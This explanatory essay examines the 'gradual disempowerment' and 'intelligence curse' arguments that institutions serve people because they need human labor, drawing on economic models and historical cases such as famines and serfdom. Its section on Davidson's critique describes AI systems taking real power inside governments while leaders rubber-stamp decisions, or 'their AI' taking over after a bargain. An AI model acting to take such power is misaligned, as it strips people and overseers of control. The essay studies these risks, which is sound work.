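# Human participation and why institutions serve people

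## The claim and its versions

Economies, states and cultures do a great deal for people, and one explanation is that they cannot run without people. Buying a coffee is an example. In a rich city, anyone with a few dollars can get one almost any morning because farmers, agricultural scientists, truck drivers and baristas, most of them earning a living, keep a long supply chain going. None of them has to know or care about the customer. The customer has the few dollars mainly because somebody pays for the customer's own work. The example comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the work that customers are paid for. Wages would then stop reaching most people, and suppliers who served them because they could pay would lose their reason to do so.

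Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to much larger institutions. They call a system, whether an AI or a society, aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. *Institutional alignment* is therefore the degree to which an economy, a state or a culture does this. The definition deliberately leaves out justice. Human demand sustains a trafficking industry, as they note, so a market can be well aligned with its buyers while it ruins other people's lives. *Participation* covers whatever people put into institutions: labor, military service, taxes, spending, votes, creative work and attention.

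On this account, people keep institutions aligned in two ways. *Explicit control* is deliberate steering, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. *Implicit alignment* is the incentive an institution has to serve people because it needs their work and cooperation, whether or not anyone is trying to steer it. A government that depends on a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools even if no voter asks for them. The two overlap. A strike, for example, is deliberate, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers.

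### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues released the argument in January 2025. That July they published a shorter version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as a position paper titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its steps are:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people at present, though nothing in their nature guarantees this.
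2. Explicit control and implicit alignment keep them that way. The implicit part is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.
3. If institutions come to rely less on human labor and thought, both explicit control and implicit alignment weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
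5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. Companies with more money can buy more influence over policy, which can bring them still more money.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several institutions at once, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

Competition drives this process, so it can happen without any AI system seizing power. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps humans in its army and ministries falls behind a rival that automates. People could notice and object, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the obvious remedies rely on institutions under the same pressure. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to citizens, it fixes the economic problem for now but leaves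 them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the story leads towards disaster. People in the story gradually become irrelevant without organizing to prevent it, which is not how societies have usually responded to disruptive technologies. This is a fair objection to the forecast, but it does less damage to step 3, because under that step strikes and protests themselves lose force as institutions stop needing the people who take part. The objection gives good reason to expect that ordinary people would resist, but much less reason to expect that they would succeed.

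### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April of that year, by considering the self-interest of powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape the world. They argue that these actors look after ordinary people because people bring a return on investment, usually as taxes or profits, and because people affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. Once AI can replace labor, they argue, revenue comes from AI, and spending on schools, salaries or a welfare state no longer pays for itself, so powerful actors stop investing in people. The name adapts the "resource curse" of oil states, which can fund themselves without a productive population. Drago and Laine use teachers to show how this differs from ordinary job loss. Parents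 may go on preferring human teachers indefinitely, but that won't keep schools open if nobody with money has a reason to fund them.

The premise has since appeared in policy writing. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) assumes that governments will respond less to citizens whose support they no longer need, and concludes that legislatures should pass taxes on AI before that happens. A narrower version, which has some support inside the AI industry, concerns only democracy. It holds that ordinary citizens have a say in government ultimately because the economy cannot operate without them, so the vote may lose that support once the economy no longer needs them.

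### Necessary, sufficient, or one cause among several

These statements sound alike, but people use them to make three different claims, which call for different evidence.

The boldest is that participation is *necessary*: institutions that stop needing people will sooner or later stop serving them, whatever else is in place. The executive summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* is written this way. Institutional alignment, it says, has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". The evidence against this would be a population that some institution did not need and nevertheless served well for a long time. Such cases are harder to find than one might think. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, they have working children, and today's workers expect to retire. They may be living on other people's *leverage*, the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening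 to withhold something the other side needs. A clean counterexample has to rule that out. It also has to last, since the claim is about stability, and ten good years would not refute it. (Kulveit and colleagues don't say how many years would. Without some limit the claim can survive almost anything, so several decades of good treatment ought to count heavily.)

Another difficulty, whichever cases are chosen, is that no institution has yet been able to do without people altogether. All the historical evidence concerns either particular groups that institutions could spare or states that needed their citizens somewhat less than other states did. Extrapolating from this evidence to a world where institutions need nobody is a big leap, and could err in either direction.

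A second claim is that participation is *sufficient*: institutions that need people will serve them. Hardly anyone defends this outright, and slavery refutes it, since slave owners badly needed their slaves' labor but not their consent. Kulveit and colleagues grant that states which relied on human beings have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They make the weaker claim that dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. As co-author David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs an interview podcast, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

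That claim is about the minimum treatment people can expect. Regimes that starved or killed a large part of a population they needed, and survived, would count against it. In the same interview, Duvenaud names North Korea as a state whose people have almost no say in how it treats them, though it still needs them to farm and serve in the army. The example shows at least how low the minimum can be. Whether being useful is sufficient for decent treatment also matters in practice, because Drago and Laine want to build technologies that keep people economically relevant, and this protects people only to the extent that usefulness brings decent treatment.

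The third claim is that participation is *one cause among several*, alongside elections, law, moral conviction and institutional habit. Most of the literature falls back on something like this when it goes into detail. The chapter on states in *Gradual Disempowerment* credits human involvement with "the majority of alignment", which leaves some of it to other causes. 80,000 Hours' short problem profile, *Gradual disempowerment*, restates the argument with "multiple factors" holding institutions in line. In the essay on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe incentives as strong in the long run but not absolute, because cultures and governments have a lot of inertia. They also name two exceptions to their analogy: Norway, which was a working democracy before it found oil, and Oman, whose ruler built a welfare state because he feared revolt.

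Two findings would count against this modest version. One is that, among otherwise similar countries or groups, those that institutions need more do no better than the rest. The other is that good treatment comes before the need for people, as it might if schools built for other reasons later produced a skilled workforce that the economy came to rely on. Even so, the claim that this need is "one cause among several" is hard to refute, and it is not very informative until somebody estimates how large the effect is.

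Much then depends on whether the other causes can work without participation. The right to vote is *de jure power*, which the law grants. *De facto power* comes from force, wealth, organization or the ability to disrupt, whatever the law says. Suppose governments honor election results only because the population could otherwise strike, withhold taxes or revolt. Then the vote depends on participation, and voting and being needed are really one protection, though they look like two. If officials honor elections from conviction or habit, or because courts and rival politicians make them, the vote might survive after the economy stops needing voters. The catastrophe in step 6 requires something close to the necessity claim. If participation is one cause among several, the conclusion is weaker. People would lose a protection, and how much worse off they'd be would depend on what remains.

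### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, in a world that may be very rich.

People's share of the economy can fall sharply without any fall in what they consume. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger while the share going to household consumption falls to 7%. Households would consume as much as before, but 93% of output would go to something else. If *Y* is total output, *s* the share that people command and *p* the price of what they need relative to other goods, then relative disempowerment is a fall in *s*, and absolute disempowerment is a fall in *sY/p* below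 what people need to live on. Growth in *Y* can hide a falling *s* for a long time. The danger is that *p* rises as AI operations bid for the same land, energy and raw materials that people use for food and housing. If *p* doubled in the example, households could afford only half of what they have now.

The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment also applies to the state. A relatively disempowered citizenry might enjoy low crime, efficient services and regular elections, while politicians rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and protests no longer have much effect. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would manage its citizens as a nuisance or a threat. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists are in some ways more productive than ever but whose cultures are marginal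 in the countries around them.

Relative disempowerment is much easier to argue for than destitution, because it requires only that people's share falls. Destitution also requires further assumptions, chiefly that nobody with power chooses to spend a small part of a vast output on keeping people alive and well.

### Most people or everyone

Tom Davidson, who also works on the risk of AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI (AI that doesn't faithfully pursue what the people in charge of it want) or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. He accepts that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose labor has no value, but points out that some people would still own the capital, collect the income from it and hold office. He asks how presidents and company heads would lose control when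 truthful AI advisers could warn them and they would have only a few dozen people to bargain with. His rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives only a brief answer. It says that the debate has focused on power concentrating among a small group of humans, but that power might instead pass to AI systems, whose work would be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee. Some AI systems might even own themselves. The co-authors expanded on this in the comments under Davidson's post. Kulveit pointed out that people can keep formal power without keeping real power, as in Britain, where much is done in the name of a king who decides almost none of it. He expects the AI systems inside a government to serve the institution, leaving the people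 at its head to rubber-stamp decisions. Another co-author imagined leaders knowingly accepting a bad bargain in which they get a century of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Their rivals would have to accept the same terms to keep up.

In the interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud draws a similar lesson from England's aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. However, the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats, and the parliaments that took power from kings, were other people with leverage of their own. Parliaments won that power partly by force, and one commenter reminded Kulveit that Charles I was beheaded. This history shows that an elite can lose its position, but it doesn't show power passing out of human hands altogether. Davidson asked why leaders who saw this coming wouldn't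 simply change their AI systems' goals, and he didn't get a full answer. He did try to build the strongest case against his own view, imagining some twenty AI companies, rival blocs, and leaders who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. He found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, though still not likely.

For most people, the disagreement matters less than it seems. Davidson and the co-authors agree that ordinary citizens could lose their influence over institutions once their labor has no value. A worker without leverage is in much the same position whether decisions come from a handful of owners or from software that nobody controls. The disagreement does affect the remedy, because if a few people keep control, their goodwill, their fear of one another and the laws that bind them might still protect everyone else.

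### The channels

People are useful to institutions in several capacities, and the claim could hold for one and fail for another.

- **Soldiers, police and officials** can refuse orders, and states have had reasons to educate them and keep them loyal.
- **Taxpayers** fund most governments. A *rentier state* lives mainly on oil or other outside income, and so needs them less.
- **Workers** receive the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to them instead of to owners of capital. Their earnings may also affect *political responsiveness*, or how closely policy follows the preferences of a given group.
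- **Strikers, boycotters and protesters** practice *noncooperation*, an organized refusal to work, buy, pay or obey.
- **Consumers and owners of capital** direct production through what they buy and where they invest.
- **Audiences and creators** decide which ideas and works spread, at least while both are human.

Even when none of these channels protects people, votes, legal rights and moral commitment might still do so. An *unconditional transfer*, which is money paid without requiring work or political support, might also protect people, but recipients would still need some way to keep the payments coming.

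## How well institutions serve people now

The argument begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with people at present. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues cite consumer spending's large share of American GDP and the labor share, which has stayed near 60% for over a century. These figures show that the economy depends on people's work and spending, but not that it treats people well, since a badly paid miner also works and spends.

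How well institutions serve people depends largely on what counts as serving them. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by what people want, which suggests asking them. One could instead measure how well people live, regardless of what they say about it, or only whether institutions protect them from the worst harms. These measures can give very different results.

### Lives, incomes and opinions

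Long-run welfare figures support the premise that institutions serve people. Worldwide life expectancy is now 73.8 years, according to *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute INED compiles from UN data. The number of people in extreme poverty, living on less than $3 a day, fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview. Deaths of children under five have more than halved since 2000.

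The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that one person in ten is extremely poor, the same share as in 2019. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that life expectancy has not quite returned to its 2019 level.

Falling death rates are also an ambiguous sign. Vaccines and fertilizers get cheaper and better, so people can live longer under a government that serves them no better than the last one did. A better measure seems to be how much harm institutions leave in place that they could prevent cheaply. *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), a joint release from the World Health Organization and other UN bodies, estimates that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, most of them from causes that proven, low-cost care can prevent. It also estimates that each dollar spent on child survival returns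 up to twenty dollars in social and economic benefits. If the need for future workers strongly motivated governments, we would expect them to prevent more of these deaths. Perhaps the benefits come too late, and are spread across too many people, to persuade a finance minister, but in that case the incentive is weaker than the theory suggests.

Nor does having work reliably bring a decent income. Adults in poor households are employed at rates only 6 percentage points below those of other adults, by the World Bank's count, but earn far less. Raising poor workers' earnings to what comparable workers get could cut poverty by nearly half, whereas getting 75% of working-age adults in poor households into work would cut it by a fifth. (Many of the poorest work their own plots or run tiny household businesses, so it's debatable how much any large institution depends on them.)

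Institutions look worst in opinion surveys. *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (Schulman and Wike, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 20,000 people in 16 high-income countries. In the median country, 54% were dissatisfied with the way their democracy works and 45% were satisfied. The satisfied share ranged from 76% in Sweden to 23% in Greece, with the United States at 30%.

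Satisfaction with democracy is limited evidence of how well institutions serve people. In South Korea it rose from 28% to 61% in a single year, after the former opposition leader replaced an impeached president. South Korean institutions presumably didn't become twice as good at serving people that year, and the answers probably depend heavily on who is in office. ThePrint's *74% Indians 'satisfied' with democracy, 2nd-highest among 23 countries surveyed* reported 74% satisfaction in India and 24% in Japan for the 2025 round, although the Japanese are much richer and live much longer. Studies of whose opinions government policy follows come closer to measuring whether institutions do what people want, and they belong with the evidence on workers and political influence.

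### Products that harm their buyers

Purchases are another possible guide to what people want, and *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on them heavily, since it holds that the preferences people reveal as consumers are most of what drives the economy. Tobacco is an awkward case for that view. According to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), it has about 1.2 billion users and kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million nonsmokers exposed to secondhand smoke. Over 60% of smokers across the countries with survey data say they intend to quit, although sales alone would suggest that the industry gives its customers what they want. Addiction, which is itself part of the harm, keeps them buying.

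Cigarette companies need smokers, but this gives them little reason to keep any particular smoker alive. Tobacco kills up to half of the users who don't quit, according to WHO's *FCTC 2030*, and the companies stay in business as long as new customers replace those who die.

Governments have acted against tobacco, and its use has declined steadily since 2010, but they have been slow. WHO considers taxes the most cost-effective way to reduce tobacco use, yet only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's population, tax tobacco at the level it recommends. Most governments still let tobacco be sold cheaply, even though it disables and kills workers they are supposed to need.

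### Famine under rulers who needed the harvest

In the late 1950s about 80% of China's population worked in agriculture. The state took grain from them to feed city workers, pay for foreign industrial equipment and build up reserves, so its plans for industry depended on the peasants. In 1959–61, between 16.5 and 45 million people died of hunger, most of them in the countryside. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, take that range from three earlier estimates, the middle one being 30 million. In Sichuan province alone 10.3 million people died, which World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* ranks as the deadliest single famine of the past 150 years.

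Meng and colleagues found that, after the state took its share, rural areas had on average almost three times as much food as they needed to prevent high mortality. But the food was badly distributed, and more people died in the regions that produced more grain per head. Officials at the time exaggerated harvests, which could have created this pattern artificially. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they rebuilt the production figures from weather, soil suitability and other data that nobody had reason to falsify.

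Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the state fixed each region's grain quota in advance from past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose two regions each need 60 units of grain. The state expects the first to grow 100 units and sets its quota at 40, and expects the second to grow 70 and sets its quota at 10. If both harvests come in 20% short, the first region grows 80 units and keeps 40, while the second grows 56 and keeps 46, so the more productive region has less to eat. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths, which leaves many that the radical policies of the time could explain.

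The quotas were meant to leave rural workers enough food to stay productive. The government therefore had a motive to feed the peasants, because it needed their work, but it also had to know where the harvest had failed, and a weak and politically tense administration passed on that information poorly. The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar, well-known argument that functioning democracies with a free press don't have major famines, because newspapers report hunger early and a government that faces an opposition and an election suffers politically if it ignores the reports. Sen mainly contrasted China with India, which was also poor and mostly rural but has had no famine anywhere near the scale of China's since independence in 1947.

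Sen and Jean Drèze later calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. India did better at avoiding the worst outcome, but China did better at keeping people alive in ordinary years, and Sen did not conclude that India served its people better overall.

### Equal need, unequal treatment

Countries that depend on human labor to a similar degree can treat people very differently, as China and India did around 1960. North and South Korea were a single country until 1945, and both still rely on their people to work in factories and serve as conscripts. Famine killed perhaps 2–3 million North Koreans in the 1990s, while South Koreans got richer and voted governments out of office. Treatment can also change within one country while its dependence on labor stays about the same. Labor received about 60% of American income in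 the 1920s, when Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting and there was no federal old-age pension, and it received about the same share after both of those things had changed. Slaveholders and the lords who held serfs also depended on human labor, and they treated people even more harshly.

Life expectancy ranges from 55.0 years in Nigeria to 86.7 in Monaco, according to Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*. The two are hard to compare, because Nigeria's government gets much of its money from oil and Monaco is a haven for the rich. There is also no standard measure of how much a country's institutions need its people. The labor share is a rough substitute, because it measures what workers are paid rather than how much they are needed. But every country's economy and army still need people, so dependence alone can't explain the enormous differences in how well people are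 treated.

Dependence can still be important. A house fire needs oxygen, even though oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the one next door didn't. If every country depends on its people, comparing countries can show what else matters, but it reveals little about what would happen if that dependence disappeared.

Democracy is an obvious candidate for what else matters. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. A simple comparison would mislead, because democracies are richer to begin with and because countries tend to democratize just after their economies have slumped. They therefore estimated

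*y<sub>ct</sub> = βD<sub>ct</sub> + γ₁y<sub>c,t−1</sub> + … + γ₄y<sub>c,t−4</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>ct</sub>*

where *y* is the logarithm of GDP per head in country *c* and year *t*, and *D* is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier values of *y* account for the slump, *α* for permanent differences between countries, *δ* for worldwide booms and recessions, and *ε* for everything else. Democracy adds about 0.8% to GDP in the first year (*β*), and most of each year's gain carries over to the next, so the effect builds up to *β*/(1 − Σ*γ*), or about 21%. After 25 years it is 17%. Two other methods gave 20–25%. One of them used waves of democratization among a country's neighbors to isolate changes that its own economy hadn't caused.

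Another of their results is more relevant here, because GDP doesn't directly measure how well institutions serve people. After a transition to democracy, governments collected more tax, more children went to school and fewer of them died. Child mortality was about a fifth lower after 25 years according to the basic method, and lower still according to the other two.

Reanalyses of the growth result disagree. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected for known statistical biases and got larger effects. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) allows for more hidden differences between countries and has a preferred long-run estimate of about 12%. But when Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, dropped the assumption that all countries share the same underlying growth trend,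 the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Jiao (2026), in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, removed outlying observations and couldn't rule out an effect of zero, but found little sign that democracy holds growth back. Unlike the others, *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) finds that more democratic countries have grown more slowly since 2000.

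A modest positive effect on growth looks more likely than not, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the 20% estimate. These disputes aren't directly about child mortality, but the child mortality result comes from the same data and similar assumptions. Democracy can't be the whole explanation either. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that democratization, as they measure it, would bring North Korea closer to the average electoral democracy, in a group that includes Bangladesh and Nepal, rather than turn it into South Korea. Democracy also isn't really a separate cause if the vote itself depends on participation.

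### A floor instead of a level

Kulveit and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, because they claim only that a system that depends on people will eventually collapse if it fails to meet their basic needs.

The famines are the natural test of the collapse claim, and they mostly contradict it. China's Communist Party stayed in power after its famine and still governs today. The Kim family still rules North Korea after a famine that is commonly thought to have killed about a tenth of the population. Up to 6.5 million people died in the Soviet famine that began in 1932, and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. If a collapse almost sixty years later counts as support for the claim, hardly any government could be a counterexample.

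A weaker version of the argument is that rulers will at least keep their workforce alive. China's experience partly supports this. It set its quotas with this aim, and working-age adults survived the famine at higher rates than small children and the elderly, though these groups are the most vulnerable in most famines, whatever the government wants. China also changed course within about three years, taking less from the countryside and importing grain. The need for a harvest was probably one reason, but it is hard to separate from the alarm of officials who could see what was happening.

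Even this weaker floor is very low, because a ruler can need peasants as a group without needing each of them. A ruler with no peasants has no harvest. But when one peasant dies, the ruler loses only the small amount that peasant added to the harvest, minus the food the peasant would have eaten. On crowded farmland, that net loss may be close to zero. China had around 650 million people, so the famine killed somewhere between 2.5% and 7% of them. A government can lose that many workers and still have a workforce.

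Rulers who depend on peasants' labor have a reason not to lose the whole peasantry, but much less reason to protect any particular village. This dependence also doesn't explain most of what people value in today's institutions, such as schools, pensions and fair courts, which must have other causes. A ruler who could bring in the harvest without peasants would lack even that reason to keep them, and whether anyone got fed would depend entirely on those other causes.

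## When being needed gives people bargaining power

In 1959 the Chinese state's industrial plans depended on the food peasants grew, yet the peasants couldn't make the state leave them enough to eat. Workers elsewhere have used the same kind of dependence to win higher pay and political rights. Much of the difference comes from whether people can withhold what they contribute and how easily the other side can stop them.

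### What a threat is worth

Suppose a group threatens to stop cooperating with an institution. Four quantities determine how much the threat can win:

- *V* is the value the institution would lose if the whole group withdrew and nobody replaced it.
- *s* is the share of that loss that substitutes, such as other workers or machines, could make good.
- *p* is the chance that the group holds together.
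- *c* is what it would cost the institution to force the group to comply.

(The letters *s* and *p* had other meanings in the earlier example about household consumption.) If the institution refuses and the group holds together, the institution loses (1 − *s*)*V*. Its expected loss is therefore *p*(1 − *s*)*V*. Alternatively, it can pay *c* and use force. A purely self-interested institution won't concede more than the cheaper of these options would cost it, so

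*concession ≤ the smaller of p(1 − s)V and c.*

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. Let *V* = 100 and *p* = 0.5, and suppose force is very expensive. The threat is worth 50 if the group has no substitutes, and 10 if substitutes can replace 80% of what the group does. If force costs only 5, the institution concedes at most 5 in both cases.

When force costs the state that little, substitutes make no difference until they can replace more than 90% of the group's contribution, because only then does the threat fall below 5. People whom the state can already coerce at little cost have little leverage to lose. Partial replacement can also leave leverage intact if the remaining work becomes more valuable. With *V* = 500 and *s* = 0.8, the threat is worth 50 again, so people who do the few tasks that machines still can't do might bargain quite successfully for a while. But at *s*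 = 0.99, the threat is worth only 2.5.

The Black Death gives some evidence that being needed protects people less when substitutes are available. The plague killed about 40% of Europe's population in the middle of the fourteenth century, and many Christians blamed Jews for it. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities beforehand, and mobs and authorities killed or expelled half of these communities. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) review the research on this in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, including their own study of 124 cities. Cities where more people died were less likely to persecute Jews, which they attribute to Jewish merchants, doctors and lenders being more economically valuable in a depleted city. This protection was stronger where Jews lent money, but it disappeared where other lenders were nearby.

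Being useful did not reliably protect even communities that were hard to replace. It protected Jews less in cities close to places where Christians had earlier accused Jews of ritual murder. Jedwab and colleagues also report that cities that carried out pogroms grew 30% more slowly per century than those that protected their Jewish communities. People sometimes destroy communities they need, so a formula that assumes self-interest will overstate how safe useful people are.

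A large group usually has a low chance, *p*, of holding together. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) points out that in a society of a million people, someone who works for a common goal bears the whole burden of that effort and gets about a millionth of the benefit. He uses this to explain why rulers who inflict terrible suffering often stay in power. Their subjects would be better off without them, but each subject does better by letting others take the risk of removing them. Strikers have found ways around this problem, though not easily.

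### Rulers who invest in their subjects

Being needed can also benefit people who cannot threaten anyone. Olson came to this idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who suppressed bandits in his territory but taxed it heavily. Most people there apparently preferred him to roving bandits despite the taxes.

Olson argues that roving bandits have no reason to leave anything behind, so people living among them have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and monopolizes theft in one area, does better by taking a regular share. His subjects then keep producing, and he gains by protecting them from murder and other thieves. He will also pay for public goods, such as roads, if they raise taxable income enough. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water.

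The ruler's share of national income determines how much he spends on public goods. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he spends until the last dollar raises national income by three dollars, which just returns his dollar. Azfar and McGuire (2001) show in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that, in general, he spends until the marginal product of public goods, the extra output from one more dollar of spending, equals 1 divided by his tax rate.

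A simplified version shows what happens when the economy needs people less. Let *G* be what the ruler spends on people, *k* the degree to which output depends on that spending, *M* the output of machines that run without people, and *t* a fixed tax rate. The ruler chooses *G* to maximize what he has left:

*t(M + k√G) − G.*

An extra dollar of *G* brings in *tk*/(2√*G*) in tax. Setting this equal to 1 gives

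*G = (tk/2)².*

At *t* = 0.5, the ruler spends 100 when *k* = 40, 25 when *k* = 20 and 1 when *k* = 4. These amounts don't depend on machine output. With *k* = 40 and no machines, he collects 200 in tax and spends half of it on his subjects. With *k* = 4 and *M* = 10,000, he collects about 5,000 and spends 1. He could easily afford to spend more, but the extra spending would bring in less tax than it cost him.

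The square root is a convenient assumption, and another function would make spending fall faster or slower. The conclusion that *M* doesn't affect spending is more robust, provided the machines run without people. If a ruler needs educated engineers to keep the machines going, spending on people still raises output, and *k* hasn't fallen as far as it seemed.

This model leaves out votes, law and goodwill. A crude way to add them is to suppose that the ruler also values *a*√*G*, because he likes his subjects, fears losing an election or faces courts that would punish neglect. He then spends ((*tk* + *a*)/2)². With *a* = 10, he spends 25 even on people who add nothing to output. A very rich ruler might spend much more, since he'd hardly miss the money. The disagreement over whether participation is *necessary* is largely about whether *a* stays high when *k* falls.

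Even when *k* is high, the ruler's interests overlap only partly with his subjects'. He pays for a school if it makes future taxpayers more productive, but a pension for someone who will never work again brings him nothing. The overlap also depends on the ruler caring about the future. Olson notes that a ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, which makes him a roving bandit again.

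Some evidence suggests that rulers are more likely to protect a population when they have a larger stake in it. Jedwab and colleagues describe research by Finley and Koyama on 340 Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire during the Black Death. Pogroms were more violent in self-governing cities and in places ruled by bishops or archbishops than in lands ruled by the emperor or a major secular prince. Finley and Koyama attribute this to competition for power among several authorities, which left none with a large enough stake in protecting Jews. Church rulers and townspeople may have had other motives too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

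### Wages and serfdom after the Black Death

If being needed gives people bargaining power, the survivors of the Black Death should have done well. Far fewer people were left to work the same amount of land.

In western Europe many of them did. English real wages rose until the middle of the fifteenth century. In the parts of Europe with usable records, mostly in Italy, the richest tenth's share of wealth fell from 65–70% in the early fourteenth century to about 50% by 1450. The wage figures probably exaggerate the gain. The historian John Hatcher doubts that an ordinary farm laborer could find 250 days of work a year at the recorded rates, and the number of weekday holidays had roughly doubled. Jedwab and colleagues still conclude that ordinary people's living standards rose.

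Landowners resisted the new terms. Many peasants were serfs, who were bound to a lord and owed him labor or other dues, and English lords tried to keep extracting these dues. This, together with high taxes, provoked the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Serfdom still declined across most of western Europe and had largely disappeared by 1500.

Serfdom grew harsher farther east, in what historians call the "second serfdom". *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how this worked in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Between 1450 and 1500 the crown and parliament passed laws that let landlords demand more unpaid labor and restrict migration. A serf needed the lord's consent to move, even to another village on the same estate. Landlords had to return each other's runaways, and serf communities often reported escapes because those who stayed had to do the missing person's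 share of the work. Landlords put down a general uprising in 1680 with the state's help, and Bohemian peasants owed compulsory labor until 1848.

The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population loss could not explain either outcome, since similar losses had led to opposite results. He thought class struggle decided whether serfdom survived. The comparison is looser than it looks, because the Bohemian laws came a century after the plague, when much else had changed. But it is still a serious problem for the idea that scarce workers automatically do well.

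### How scarcity encourages coercion

In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar proposed that scarce labor gives landowners a reason to enslave people. Where good land is free for the taking, a peasant won't work for a landowner for less than he could earn on his own farm. The landowner has to pay him nearly everything he produces and has too little left to live on. So free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, and therefore few large landowners. If a government wants a landowning class where land is plentiful, it has to stop the peasants from leaving.

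Domar developed the idea from Russian history. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was worthless to them without peasants to work it. Then conquests along the Volga, beginning in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants moved there in large numbers. Landowners competed for those who remained. Peasants had been free before 1550, but the state gradually took away their right to move, and a century later they were serfs.

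Domar acknowledged that his hypothesis does not explain when landowners succeed in imposing serfdom or slavery. Scarce labor gives them a motive, but the outcome also depends on the government, whose behavior he took as given. He could only guess that serfdom did not return to England after the plague because landowners were divided, since those who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. He also could not explain why the American North used so few slaves.

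The leverage formula treats *c*, the cost of force, as fixed, but in practice institutions can spend money to make force cheaper. Suppose the group's threat is worth 50 and force would cost 60. The institution concedes up to 50. If spending 20 on guards would cut the cost of force to 5, the institution could use force for a total of 25, up to 25 less than it might have conceded. If the threat were worth only 10, hiring the guards would cost more than conceding. A group can therefore attract coercion because its work is valuable.

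*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who offers a worker terms and at the same time invests in "guns", which stand for guards, weapons, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing worse for the worker. A worker who refuses gets *u* − *g*, where *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative and *g* is the harm the employer can inflict before the worker gets away. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work. Harder work raises the chance *a* that the job succeeds, and the employer pays a wage only when it does.

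Each unit of guns makes refusal worse by one unit, so the employer can cut the wage for success by one unit. On average this saves *a*. The employer therefore buys guns until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

*C′(g) = a,*

where *C*(*g*) is the cost of the guns and *C′*(*g*) is the cost of one more unit. If a worker succeeds 80% of the time, a unit of guns saves 0.8 in wages, and at 40% it saves only 0.4. Employers who want more effort coerce more, and they want more effort when its product is worth more. A coerced worker is consequently worse off with a more productive employer, whereas in ordinary labor markets productive firms tend to pay better.

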